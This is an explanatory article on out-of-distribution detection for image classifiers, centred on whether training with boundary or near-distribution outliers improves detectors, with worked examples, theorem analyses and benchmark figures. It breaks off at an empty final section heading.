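# Boundary outliers in out-of-distribution detection: how training on samples near the decision boundary changes detector performance

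## Background: detectors, outlier exposure and two kinds of boundary

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising test images that belong to none of the classes an image classifier learned to label. These images are called OOD data, and images from the distribution the classifier trained on are called in-distribution (ID) data. Without a detector, a classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs labels a teapot "cat" or "dog". *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example of the harm, in which an automated diagnosis system is shown a new disease and classifies it with high confidence as one it was trained to recognise.

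The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides detection methods into those that change how the classifier trains, those that work on a trained classifier, and those that rely on large pretrained models. Some methods in the first group add outliers, which are images or feature vectors from outside the task, and train the classifier to be unsure about them. The outliers can be random photographs from the web, or they can be boundary outliers, which lie close to the training data or to a decision boundary. Many researchers expect boundary outliers to improve a detector more than random ones do, but whether they do depends a good deal on which boundary they lie near.

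### Why a classifier is confident about unfamiliar images

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so they can't assign any probability to an input belonging to none of them. The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With ten classes, a logit that is 7 higher than the other nine gets a probability of 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of classifiers' overconfidence to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was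 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a network can become more confident as inputs move away from its training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Almost any input, multiplied by a large enough number, enters an unbounded region and stays there as the multiplier grows. Each logit then changes at its own constant rate, so the top logit's lead grows without limit and its probability tends to 1. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in a region.

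Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a fixed range. On real images they measured a milder version of the same effect. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a mean top probability of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other objects. Confidence on the last two sets is far too high, but it is lower than on the CIFAR-10 test images, and a detector can use that difference.

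### Scores and thresholds

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score reduces the classifier's output to one number, and the detector flags an image as out-of-distribution if that number falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using ID data alone, for instance so that 95% of ID images pass, because they do not know in advance which out-of-distribution images the detector will receive.

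The oldest common score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p(k \mid x)$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The detector labels an input OOD when this value is low.

The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In its simplest form it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

and a high value means OOD. The two scores differ by exactly one term: the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. Softmax thus discards the overall size of the logits and keeps only the gaps between them. Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave them top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which no sensible threshold would separate. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

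The reject-class score needs a different network, with a (K+1)th output for "none of the known classes". The score is the probability of that output. ID data contain no examples of this extra class, so training also requires outliers.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Nearly all experiments on detectors report two measures. FPR95 is the error rate on one group of images (ID or OOD) when the detector classifies 95% of the other group correctly, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a random ID image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

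Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images, with higher scores for images that look more foreign:

| OOD score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

To accept 19 of the 20 ID images (95%), the detector must accept every image that scores 0.35 or lower. That includes five of the 20 OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%. If OOD is the positive class instead, the detector must flag 19 of the 20 OOD images, which means flagging every image that scores 0.30 or higher. That includes two of the 20 ID images, so FPR95 is 10%.

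Papers use the name FPR95 for two different figures, both of which can describe the same detector. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD images as the positive group and count the ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. Liu and colleagues treat ID images as positive and count the OOD images wrongly accepted as ID, as does most later work on boundary outliers. FPR95 values are therefore not comparable between the two conventions.

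AUROC has no such ambiguity, because swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the score does not change it, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note. In the example, the OOD image has the higher score in 357 of the 400 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so AUROC is 89%.

### Outlier exposure

A finished classifier may separate ID from OOD images poorly under any score. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, changes the classifier itself by adding a second term to the training loss:

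$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\left[L_{\text{out}}(x')\right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on ID images, which is low when the classifier assigns high probability to the correct label. The second is computed on outliers and weighted by λ.

$L_{\text{out}}$ has two common forms. With a uniform target, it is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and an even spread over the K classes:

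$$L_{\text{out}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x')$$

With ten classes, the smallest possible loss is about 2.3, which the classifier reaches when it gives every class 10%. An outlier with 99% on one class and the rest spread evenly has a loss of about 6.1. With a reject class, the outliers become training examples of the extra class, and the loss is $-\log p(K{+}1 \mid x')$. For the energy score, Liu and colleagues instead penalize outliers whose energy is below one margin and ID images whose energy is above another.

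These formulas give a reason to choose outliers carefully. Under the uniform target, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is $p(k \mid x') - 1/K$. Under the reject class, the gradient on the extra logit is $p(K{+}1 \mid x') - 1$. Both approach zero as the classifier's output approaches the target. Images of static that already get near-uniform predictions therefore contribute almost nothing to training, however many the batch contains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) considered most random outliers uninformative, so in *ATOM* they used outlier mining, which selects outliers from the pool by how hard they are for the current detector. The gradients show that hard outliers change the network more, but not whether the change improves detection of other kinds of OOD images.

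### The class boundary, the ID-OOD boundary and resemblance

A classifier with a detector has two kinds of boundary in the space of images. The class boundary is where the classifier's prediction changes from one known class to another, and the ID-OOD boundary is where the detector switches from accepting an image as in-distribution (ID) to flagging it as out-of-distribution (OOD).

Bitterwolf and colleagues supply a convenient way to keep them apart. They write the optimal output of a classifier in terms of two quantities: $p(\text{ID} \mid x)$, the probability that the image is in-distribution at all, and $p(k \mid x, \text{ID})$, the probability of class k if it is. A perfectly trained classifier with the uniform target would output

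$$p(k \mid x) = p(\text{ID} \mid x)\, p(k \mid x, \text{ID}) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(\text{ID} \mid x)\bigr)$$

while a perfectly trained reject class would output $1 - p(\text{ID} \mid x)$. Take a cat-and-dog classifier, K = 2, and four images with invented probabilities:

| Image | Probability of ID | Cat / dog, if ID | Top probability, uniform target | Reject-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
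| Clear photo of a dog | 1.0 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Dark photo of a pet, cat or dog | 1.0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Photo of a wolf | 0.5 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Static | 0.0 | irrelevant | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The dark photo lies exactly on the class boundary but far from the edge of the distribution, because it shows an ordinary pet. Nothing about the wolf suggests a cat, so it is far from the class boundary, but it lies on the ID-OOD boundary if the detector flags images that are more likely OOD than ID.

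The maximum softmax probability mixes the two questions. It gives the dark photo and the static the same 0.50, so a detector that uses this score cannot flag one and accept the other. Two classes that tie for first place have at most 50% each, so any threshold above 0.5 flags every input on the class boundary. The reject-class score avoids this confusion at the optimum, which real networks only approximate.

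The distinction also matters for training. With two classes and a uniform target, an outlier on the class boundary already has the output that minimizes the loss, so its gradient is zero. An outlier like the wolf has a top probability of 0.75, which gives it a nonzero gradient. Findings about outliers near one boundary may therefore not apply to outliers near the other.

A near-distribution outlier resembles the training images in appearance or content, whatever score the model gives it. Training doesn't change the wolf's resemblance to a dog, so if a few epochs on wolf photographs bring its probability of being ID down to 0.02, it stops being a boundary outlier but remains a near-distribution one. A classifier can also be confident on images that don't resemble its training data. Hein and colleagues altered noise images, within a fixed limit per pixel, to raise the confidence of a CIFAR-10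 classifier. The altered images had no structure resembling a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier's mean top probability on them was 1.000.

Papers use "boundary" loosely, so readers have to check what it means in each one. Chen and colleagues use "decision boundary" for the boundary between ID and OOD data. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) uses the same meaning and measures closeness to the boundary with a "boundary score", $-|g(x)|$, where $g(x)$ is the logit of the probability that x is an outlier. The score is highest where that probability is one half, which may differ from the threshold of a deployed detector because that threshold depends on the 95% rule. *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes informative outliers as close to ID examples, which suggests that they resemble ID data, but it selects them by a low reject-class probability, which is a property of the model.

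Even descriptions of the same method differ on which boundary its outliers lie near. Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a classifier alongside a generator of synthetic outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues place the generated images "near the classifier's decision boundary", while *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) places them on the boundary between the in-class and outlier distributions.

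### The datasets

Most of the experiments use the same few collections of small images, in three roles. Researchers train the classifier on ID data, draw training outliers from a large outlier pool, and take the OOD images for evaluation from test sets, which should not overlap with the pool.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 photographs in 10 classes; 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing | ID data; test set for CIFAR-100 classifiers |
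| CIFAR-100 | Same format and size, 100 classes | ID data; test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers |
| SVHN | 32×32 photographs of house-number digits | Test set; sometimes ID data |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64 photographs in 200 classes from ImageNet, a large labelled collection | ID data; test set for CIFAR classifiers |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 32×32 images scraped from the web | Outlier pool |
| TI-300K | 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images | Outlier pool |
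| ImageNet-RC | ImageNet at reduced resolution | Outlier pool |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but some of their classes are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. Each is a near-OOD test set for the other, because its images resemble the training classes. SVHN is a far-OOD test set for both. Many papers on outlier training average over six test sets: SVHN, Textures, the scene photographs of Places365, two versions of the scene collection LSUN, and a similar collection called iSUN. None of the six is as close to CIFAR-10 as CIFAR-100 is, so the average mostly measures far-OOD detection.

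80 Million Tiny Images was the standard outlier pool until its creators withdrew it after other researchers pointed out offensive images in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues switched to OpenImages, a collection of labelled web photographs, for their main experiments. Results published before and after the withdrawal often come from different pools as well as different methods.

### The original result

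Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a normally trained network for ten epochs with the uniform target and λ = 0.5. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers were random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. They used maximum softmax probability as the detection score for both networks on eight test sets and averaged the results over ten runs. Mean FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. Mean AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100.

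These are false-alarm rates on ID images. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare OOD images are. The tests had one OOD image for every five ID images. At that ratio, about a third of all alarms are false at an FPR95 of 9.5%, and about two thirds at 38.5%.

The averages also somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because three of the eight test sets are artificial patterns (two kinds of pixel noise, and computer-drawn blobs) that outlier exposure detects very well. On the other five, outlier exposure lowers the mean from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100.

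This comparison set random outliers from a broad pool against no outliers, so it did not test the effect of nearness. Hendrycks and colleagues took the result as evidence that outliers don't need careful selection. Earlier work had assumed that outliers must be synthetic or close to the distribution, but Hendrycks and colleagues found real and diverse images sufficient. Using only 50,000 images from the pool made a negligible difference.

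Other choices can change the figures by as much as the gains reported for many later methods. Training the CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start, instead of fine-tuning it, lowered FPR95 from 9.5% to 6.2%. Replacing the maximum softmax probability with a score that uses all the class probabilities lowered the CIFAR-100 figure from 38.5% to 33.3% on the same fine-tuned networks. The form of the outlier loss seems to matter less. Hendrycks and colleagues found the reject class less competitive, but the comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues deserves more weight because they trained both forms with the same architecture and schedule. Their means over five settings were almost identical, at 19.5% for the uniform target and 19.3% for the reject class, against 60.8% without outliers.

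Random outliers helped least with the test images that most resemble the training classes. In the original experiments, FPR95 fell only from 43.5% to 28.0% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 images, and from 64.9% to 62.1% for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images. In the second case, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training with random OpenImages outliers increased the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly accepted as in-distribution, from 80.6% without outlier training to 84.6% with the uniform target and 93.9% with the reject-class score.

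## What proofs and two-dimensional simulations show

Training on outliers closer to the training classes seems the obvious way to improve weak results on near-OOD images. The mathematical argument for using them starts with the gradient of the outlier loss.

### Why easy outliers barely change a network

The gradient of the uniform-target loss on the logit of class k, $p(k \mid x') - 1/K$, comes from writing the loss in terms of the logits:

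$$L_{\text{out}}(x') = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x')} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x')$$

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to $f_k$ gives the softmax probability of class $k$, and differentiating the average gives $1/K$. A weight $w$ affects the loss only through the logits, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is the sum over classes of $(p(k \mid x') - 1/K)\,\partial f_k/\partial w$. When the softmax assigns every class probability $1/K$, every term is zero and the outlier changes no weights.

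With ten classes, four outliers might give these gradients (the length is the square root of the sum of squares):

| Output on the outlier | Gradient on each top logit | Gradient on each other logit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on one class | +0.89 | −0.099 | 0.94 |
| 46% on each of two classes, 1% on each of the rest | +0.36 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| 19% on one class, 9% on each of the rest | +0.09 | −0.01 | 0.095 |
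| 10% on every class | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient on the logits is about ten times as large for the outlier at 99% as for the one at 19%. In the two-class example of cats and dogs, an outlier on the class boundary had no gradient, but the second row shows that with ten classes, an outlier halfway between two of them still has a large one, because the other eight probabilities are too low.

Suppose a batch holds 128 outliers. The classifier spreads its probability evenly across the classes for 120 of them and puts 99% on one class for the other eight. Only those eight produce useful gradients, and averaging the loss over the batch divides each of these gradients by 128. A batch made up entirely of such hard outliers could produce an update up to sixteen times as large.

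Easy outliers come to dominate in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector with a reject class on randomly chosen outliers and, at epoch 30, scored 400,000 images from the pool. Reject-class probabilities near 1 dominated the scores, and their share grew as training continued.

However, the gradient argument covers only the current training step. An easy outlier has no effect as long as the network's output on it stays flat. If other updates make the network confident on that outlier, the gradient returns and pushes the confidence back down, which can't happen if the easy outliers have been removed. The argument is a good reason to put more hard outliers in each batch, but it doesn't show that training can do without the easy ones.

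### A theorem about a ball-shaped detector

Chen and colleagues proved that well-placed outliers can replace part of the ID data. In their model, ID data follow a single Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$, in d dimensions. When d is large, nearly every point lies at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, so the data form a thin shell. The detector is a ball with centre u and radius r, and it accepts whatever falls inside. OOD data can follow any distribution that puts at most a small fraction $\epsilon_\tau$ of its points within a distance

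$$\tau = \sigma\sqrt{d} + \sigma\gamma + \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

of μ. The margin γ sets the gap between ID and OOD data, and the last term leaves room for an adversary who alters each coordinate by up to ε. A ball centred on μ, with radius $\sigma\sqrt{d} + \sigma\gamma$, wrongly rejects at most a fraction $e^{-c\gamma^2}$ of ID points, for some constant c. It wrongly accepts at most a fraction $\epsilon_\tau$ of OOD points.

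The learner has to estimate μ. The average of n ID points is off by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, and the detector still works if the error is at most about $\sigma\gamma$. Without outliers, n therefore has to be of order $d/\gamma^2$.

Outliers can reduce the number of ID points the learner needs. Suppose they lie on a sphere around μ that is somewhat larger than the ID shell. The learner first averages enough ID points to come within $\sigma\gamma^2$ of μ. For a margin above 1, this is a looser requirement, and about $d/\gamma^4$ points meet it. The learner then searches that neighbourhood for the centre with the fewest outliers too close to it. This rules out centres that are off to one side, because they are too close to the outliers on that side.

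Real outlier pools are less tidy, and Chen and colleagues model them as a mixture, where ν is a small number:

| Part of the pool | Share | Where the points lie | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | ν | On a sphere around the ID data | Rules out misplaced centres |
| Easy | 1 − 2ν | Very far away, from a broad Gaussian | None: every candidate centre is equally far from them |
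| Contaminated | ν | Inside the ID distribution itself | Penalizes the correct centre |

The search fails on the whole pool because most of the points provide little information and some provide the wrong information. The remedy is to keep only outliers whose distance from the provisional centre falls in a middle band [a, b]. Contaminated points are mostly closer than a, and easy ones are mostly farther than b. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that, for suitable a and b and enough outliers, about $d/\gamma^4$ ID points are enough for the resulting detector to very probably achieve error rates of the same form as the ideal ball's, though c may differ.

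A margin of $\gamma$ reduces the number of ID points needed by a factor of $\gamma^2$. If the margin grows as $d^{1/8}$, that number falls from about $d^{3/4}$ to about $d^{1/2}$. A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072 values, so γ is about 2.7 and, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number needed falls from about 410 to about 55.

But the number of outliers the theorem requires grows as $e^{C\gamma^4}$, with an unspecified constant C. In the same example $\gamma^4$ is about 55, so even C = 1 gives roughly $10^{24}$ outliers. Far fewer are needed if the informative outliers cover their sphere evenly, because the learner can then simply average the outliers in the band. In that case about $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ are enough, or some 41,000 if a tenth of the pool is informative. How useful the theorem is in practice therefore depends heavily on whether the outliers surround the data.

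The theorem favours outliers at a middle distance over both the nearest and the farthest, so "boundary" describes them only loosely. The informative sphere must lie at least a constant times $\sigma\gamma^2$ outside the ID shell so that the band can exclude contaminated points. For a margin above 1, that is farther out than the gap of $\sigma\gamma$ between ID and OOD data without an adversary. The sphere's radius can also be a constant multiple of the shell's.

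The proof also sets a and b from the radius of the informative sphere, which nobody knows for a real pool. In their image experiments, Chen and colleagues tune a cut-off on validation data instead. The model has a single Gaussian and no classes, so the theorem applies only to the ID-OOD boundary, not to outliers near a class boundary.

### The argument in POEM

Ming and colleagues argue for nearness more directly. They work with features, the vectors that a network computes just before its logits, and assume that ID features follow $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$ and outlier features $\mathcal{N}(-\mu, \sigma^2 I)$. The learner takes n points of each kind, subtracts the sum of the outliers from the sum of the ID points, and uses the result, divided by 2n, as a direction $\hat\theta$. It calls a point ID if $\hat\theta^\top x$ is positive. Both error rates then equal the tail of a standard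 normal distribution beyond

$$A = \frac{\mu^\top \hat\theta}{\sigma \lVert\hat\theta\rVert}$$

so a larger A means fewer errors.

The boundary here is the plane halfway between the two clusters, and the boundary score of a point is $-2|\mu^\top x|/\sigma^2$. Ming and colleagues suppose that the selected outliers have an average score of at least −ε, so a small ε means outliers close to the plane. Their Theorem 6.1 states that, with high probability,

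$$A \ge \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\lVert\mu\rVert^{3/2} - \sigma^2\epsilon/2}{2\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}}$$

The guaranteed value of A rises as ε shrinks, which they interpret as the benefit of mining outliers near the boundary.

The effect is small. With σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 4, the numerator is 8 − ε/2. The proof assumes that ε is at most 1, so moving the outliers onto the plane raises the guarantee by at most about 7%.

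More importantly, the theorem compares near outliers with slightly less near ones, not with random ones. Random outliers in this example have an average score of about −32. With ε = 32 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, but random outliers can still work well. With 1,000 dimensions and 50 points of each kind, random outliers average to about −μ, so $\hat\theta$ is roughly μ plus noise and A is about 3.1, giving an error rate of 0.09%. Outliers on the plane have no component along μ, so $\hat\theta$ is roughly half of μ plus the same amount of noise. A then drops to about 2.1, and the error rate rises to 1.6%.

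In this model, random outliers work better than boundary outliers because the learning rule gives every outlier the same weight, so a distant outlier pulls strongly in the right direction. A neural network trained with an outlier loss behaves differently, since outliers that it already handles well produce almost no gradient. The reversal means that the theorem gives mining little support, but it is not evidence against mining in real networks.

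Ming and colleagues also sketch a more general model, in which the cluster centres vary and the test data are shifted away from the training outliers. They expect a similar result but do not prove it, because the boundary score no longer has a simple formula.

### Whether low confidence spreads outward

Both theorems use detectors with a fixed shape, a ball or a half-space. If such a detector is right near the ID data, its shape determines how it classifies points far away. A neural network's decision boundary has no fixed shape, so training the network only near the boundary may not determine how it classifies points elsewhere.

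In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units each to classify points from two Gaussian classes in the plane and to give uniform predictions on 100 outliers. In one run, the outliers came from the whole square $[-50, 50]^2$, and the network remained overconfident in regions near the classes. In another, all 100 came from the smaller square $[-20, 20]^2$, and the network was confident only around the classes and gave near-uniform predictions in the rest of the large square.

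Lee and colleagues concluded that nearby outliers could be more effective, on the intuition that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". But density explains part of the difference. The smaller square has 16% of the larger one's area, so the same 100 points are about six times as dense there. Lee and colleagues expected that more outliers from the large square would give a similar result. Their simulation therefore supports using nearby outliers to make the most of a small number of samples.

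*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) tested the spreading claim with a similar network. The two classes were Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and every point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD. The training outliers formed a close border around each class, while the test points came from all of $[-50, 50]^2$ outside the classes.

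With a uniform target, the network was highly confident at many test points far from both classes, so a threshold on confidence could not separate ID from OOD points. When the network was trained on the same kind of outliers with a reject class instead, it assigned the distant points to that class. Vernekar and colleagues found similar results when they changed the number of hidden units, the input dimension or the activation function, though the results were less extreme with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded.

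Both versions also separated ID from OOD points well when trained on outliers from the whole square. The uniform target fails in this setting only when no training outliers fall in the distant region. This is the weakness in the gradient argument, because the distant outliers that seemed uninformative were keeping confidence low in their own region.

These results probably differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two simulations defined "near" differently. A square that reaches out to 20 contains many points well away from the classes, whereas a thin border contains none. Neither paper widened the border step by step, so the distance at which the uniform target begins to fail is unknown. Both papers present their results as plots instead of error rates.

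### Why ReLU networks stay confident far away

The theorem of Hein and colleagues about growing confidence far from the training data accounts for the difference between the two targets. A ray from the origin settles in a final linear region because the regions are convex, so it cannot return to one that it has left. There the logit of class k at the point αx is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. If k* is the class with the largest slope $v_k^\top x$, its probability is

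$$p(k^* \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k^*} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*})^\top x + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

As α grows, every exponent tends to −∞, so the probability tends to 1. With ten classes, equal constants and a largest slope only 0.1 above the others, the probability is 23% at α = 10, 94% at α = 50 and 99.96% at α = 100.

To keep its output uniform at all distances, a network would need all its logits to have exactly the same slope in every region that extends to infinity. Training near the boundary does not enforce this, and any difference in slope, however small, eventually makes the output far from uniform. Adding a reject class leaves a much weaker condition, because that class's logit only needs to have the largest slope in each of those regions, by any amount. The theorem still applies, so the network still becomes certain of one class far away, but that class can be the correct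 one, "none of the known classes". Vernekar and colleagues give a version of this reasoning and state that they cannot guarantee that training finds such a solution.

The problem comes from the architecture, not from classification itself. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Each output of such a network is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. The bumps fade with distance, so far from the training data all the outputs approach zero and the probabilities approach 1/K.

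Pixel values have a fixed range, and a noise image already has some close to the maximum, so multiplying it by almost any factor above 1 pushes some values out of range. To measure how much this limit matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied 10,000 noise images by growing factors until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the results back to the valid range and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%. They compared normally trained networks with networks also trained to be unsure about noise, including the most confidently classified variant they could find near each noise image.

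| Training data | Median factor, normal | Median factor, trained on noise | Overconfident after clipping, normal | Overconfident after clipping, trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Every network eventually became overconfident, as the theorem requires. But for CIFAR-100, training on noise eliminated overconfidence on the valid images while leaving the factor unchanged at 9.9. Training can therefore fix overconfidence on images without fixing it at infinity, so a network's behavior at infinity is a poor guide to its behavior on images.

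Boundary-only training still has this problem when pixel values are limited. Vernekar and colleagues found high confidence inside a bounded square, at most a few dozen standard deviations from the classes. High confidence requires one logit to exceed the others by only a moderate amount, and an image space with thousands of dimensions is large enough for that to happen.

### Generated outliers cover only part of the boundary

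A reject class works in the simulation because the outliers enclose both classes. If they leave a gap, the region of a known class can extend through it. Lee and colleagues proposed generating the outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes samples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. They added a term that rewards the generator for samples on which the classifier's output is uniform. The discriminator keeps the samples close to the ID data, while the added term pushes them out of the regions where the classifier is confident. Together, they should place the samples on the edge of the ID distribution.

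In a two-dimensional demonstration, the generated points followed the edge of the ID data. Vernekar and colleagues object that the classifier in that demonstration had already trained on outliers close to the ID data, so its output could guide the generator to that edge. A real application has no such outliers at the start, since the generator is meant to produce them.

When Vernekar and colleagues trained the generator and the classifier together from scratch, the points still landed close to the ID data, but they covered only part of the boundary and varied little, even after much tuning. This happened because the objective rewards each sample for its own location but has no term that rewards spreading samples around the whole boundary, so a generator can satisfy it with a single cluster of good outliers.

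This may also explain a conflict between the two papers. Lee and colleagues had tried a reject class with their generated images and found that it performed worse than the uniform target. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that gaps in the generated boundary caused the worse result. That fits their simulation, but they didn't test the explanation on images.

### An objection to the uniform target itself

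Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the uniform target even when outliers are plentiful. Their example is a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks, with a school bus as an outlier. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but a uniform target trains the network to give all three classes equal probability. They call the result over-softening.

Their Proposition 1 follows from the gradient at the start of this section. A training step of size η changes the gap between two logits from $f_i - f_j$ to $f_i - f_j - \eta\,(p_i - p_j)$. The larger logit also has the larger probability, so a small enough step always narrows the gap. As an alternative to the uniform target, Wan and colleagues divide the network's own logits on the outlier by a temperature T above 1 and use the softmax probabilities as the target. This flattens the output while keeping the order of the classes.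 The target approaches the uniform one as T goes to infinity.

Suppose that the school bus has logits of 3 for truck and 0 for cat and dog, which gives truck a probability of 91%. The target probability for truck is 33% with a uniform distribution and 69% with T = 2. One step with T = 2 narrows the gap between the truck and cat logits 38% as much as one step with the uniform target. Theorem 2 and Corollary 1 generalize this result by showing that a suitable finite temperature narrows the gap between the top two logits less than a uniform target does.

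Whether less narrowing improves detection is another matter, and it rests on Theorem 1. The theorem concerns the separation Δ, which is the mean top probability on ID data minus the mean top probability on OOD data. Let $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ be the mean gaps between the top two logits on ID and OOD data, and $v^2$ the variance of that gap on OOD data. With $g(t) = 1/(1 + (K-1)e^{-t})$, the theorem states

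$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_{\text{in}}}} - g(m_{\text{out}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g'(m_{\text{out}})\, v^2 + R$$

where R collects the remaining terms. Wan and colleagues interpret the term with $v^2$ as a penalty for narrowing the gap too far.

The formula doesn't support that interpretation. It gives an upper limit on the separation, and lowering that limit need not reduce the separation in practice. The limit also rises as the gap narrows if nothing else changes, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. In the range that the proof assumes, $m_{\text{out}} \le \log(K-1)$, both g and its derivative shrink as the gap narrows. With ten classes and $v^2 = 1$, the two subtracted terms add up to 0.57 at a gap of 2 and to 0.15 at a gap of 0. The limit is highest when the output on outliers is completely flat, because a flat output has the lowest possible top probability.

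A uniform target could still do harm by lowering the network's confidence on ID data. For example, a network trained to give uniform predictions for school buses may become less confident about trucks, because the two share features. Theorem 1 has no term for this effect, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

Wan and colleagues compared the two targets with the same outliers and the same type of network. FPR95, counted on OOD images, fell in every setting when they trained the temperature jointly with the network:

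| ID data | Near-OOD, uniform target | Near-OOD, learned temperature | Far-OOD, uniform target | Far-OOD, learned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 ImageNet classes) | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. Random soft targets, which carry no information about resemblance, produced about half of the full gain, lowering the CIFAR-100 far-OOD figure to 50.2%. The largest gain was also on far-OOD images, where resemblance to particular classes should matter least.

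These experiments vary the target but not the outliers, so they do not measure the effect of nearness. They suggest, however, that the best target may depend on how near the outliers are. Wan and colleagues note that when outliers are very unlike the ID classes, the softened targets become almost uniform and their advantage shrinks. If their account is right, the uniform target is at the greatest disadvantage with near-distribution outliers, which many methods use extra steps to collect.

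### From the plane to images

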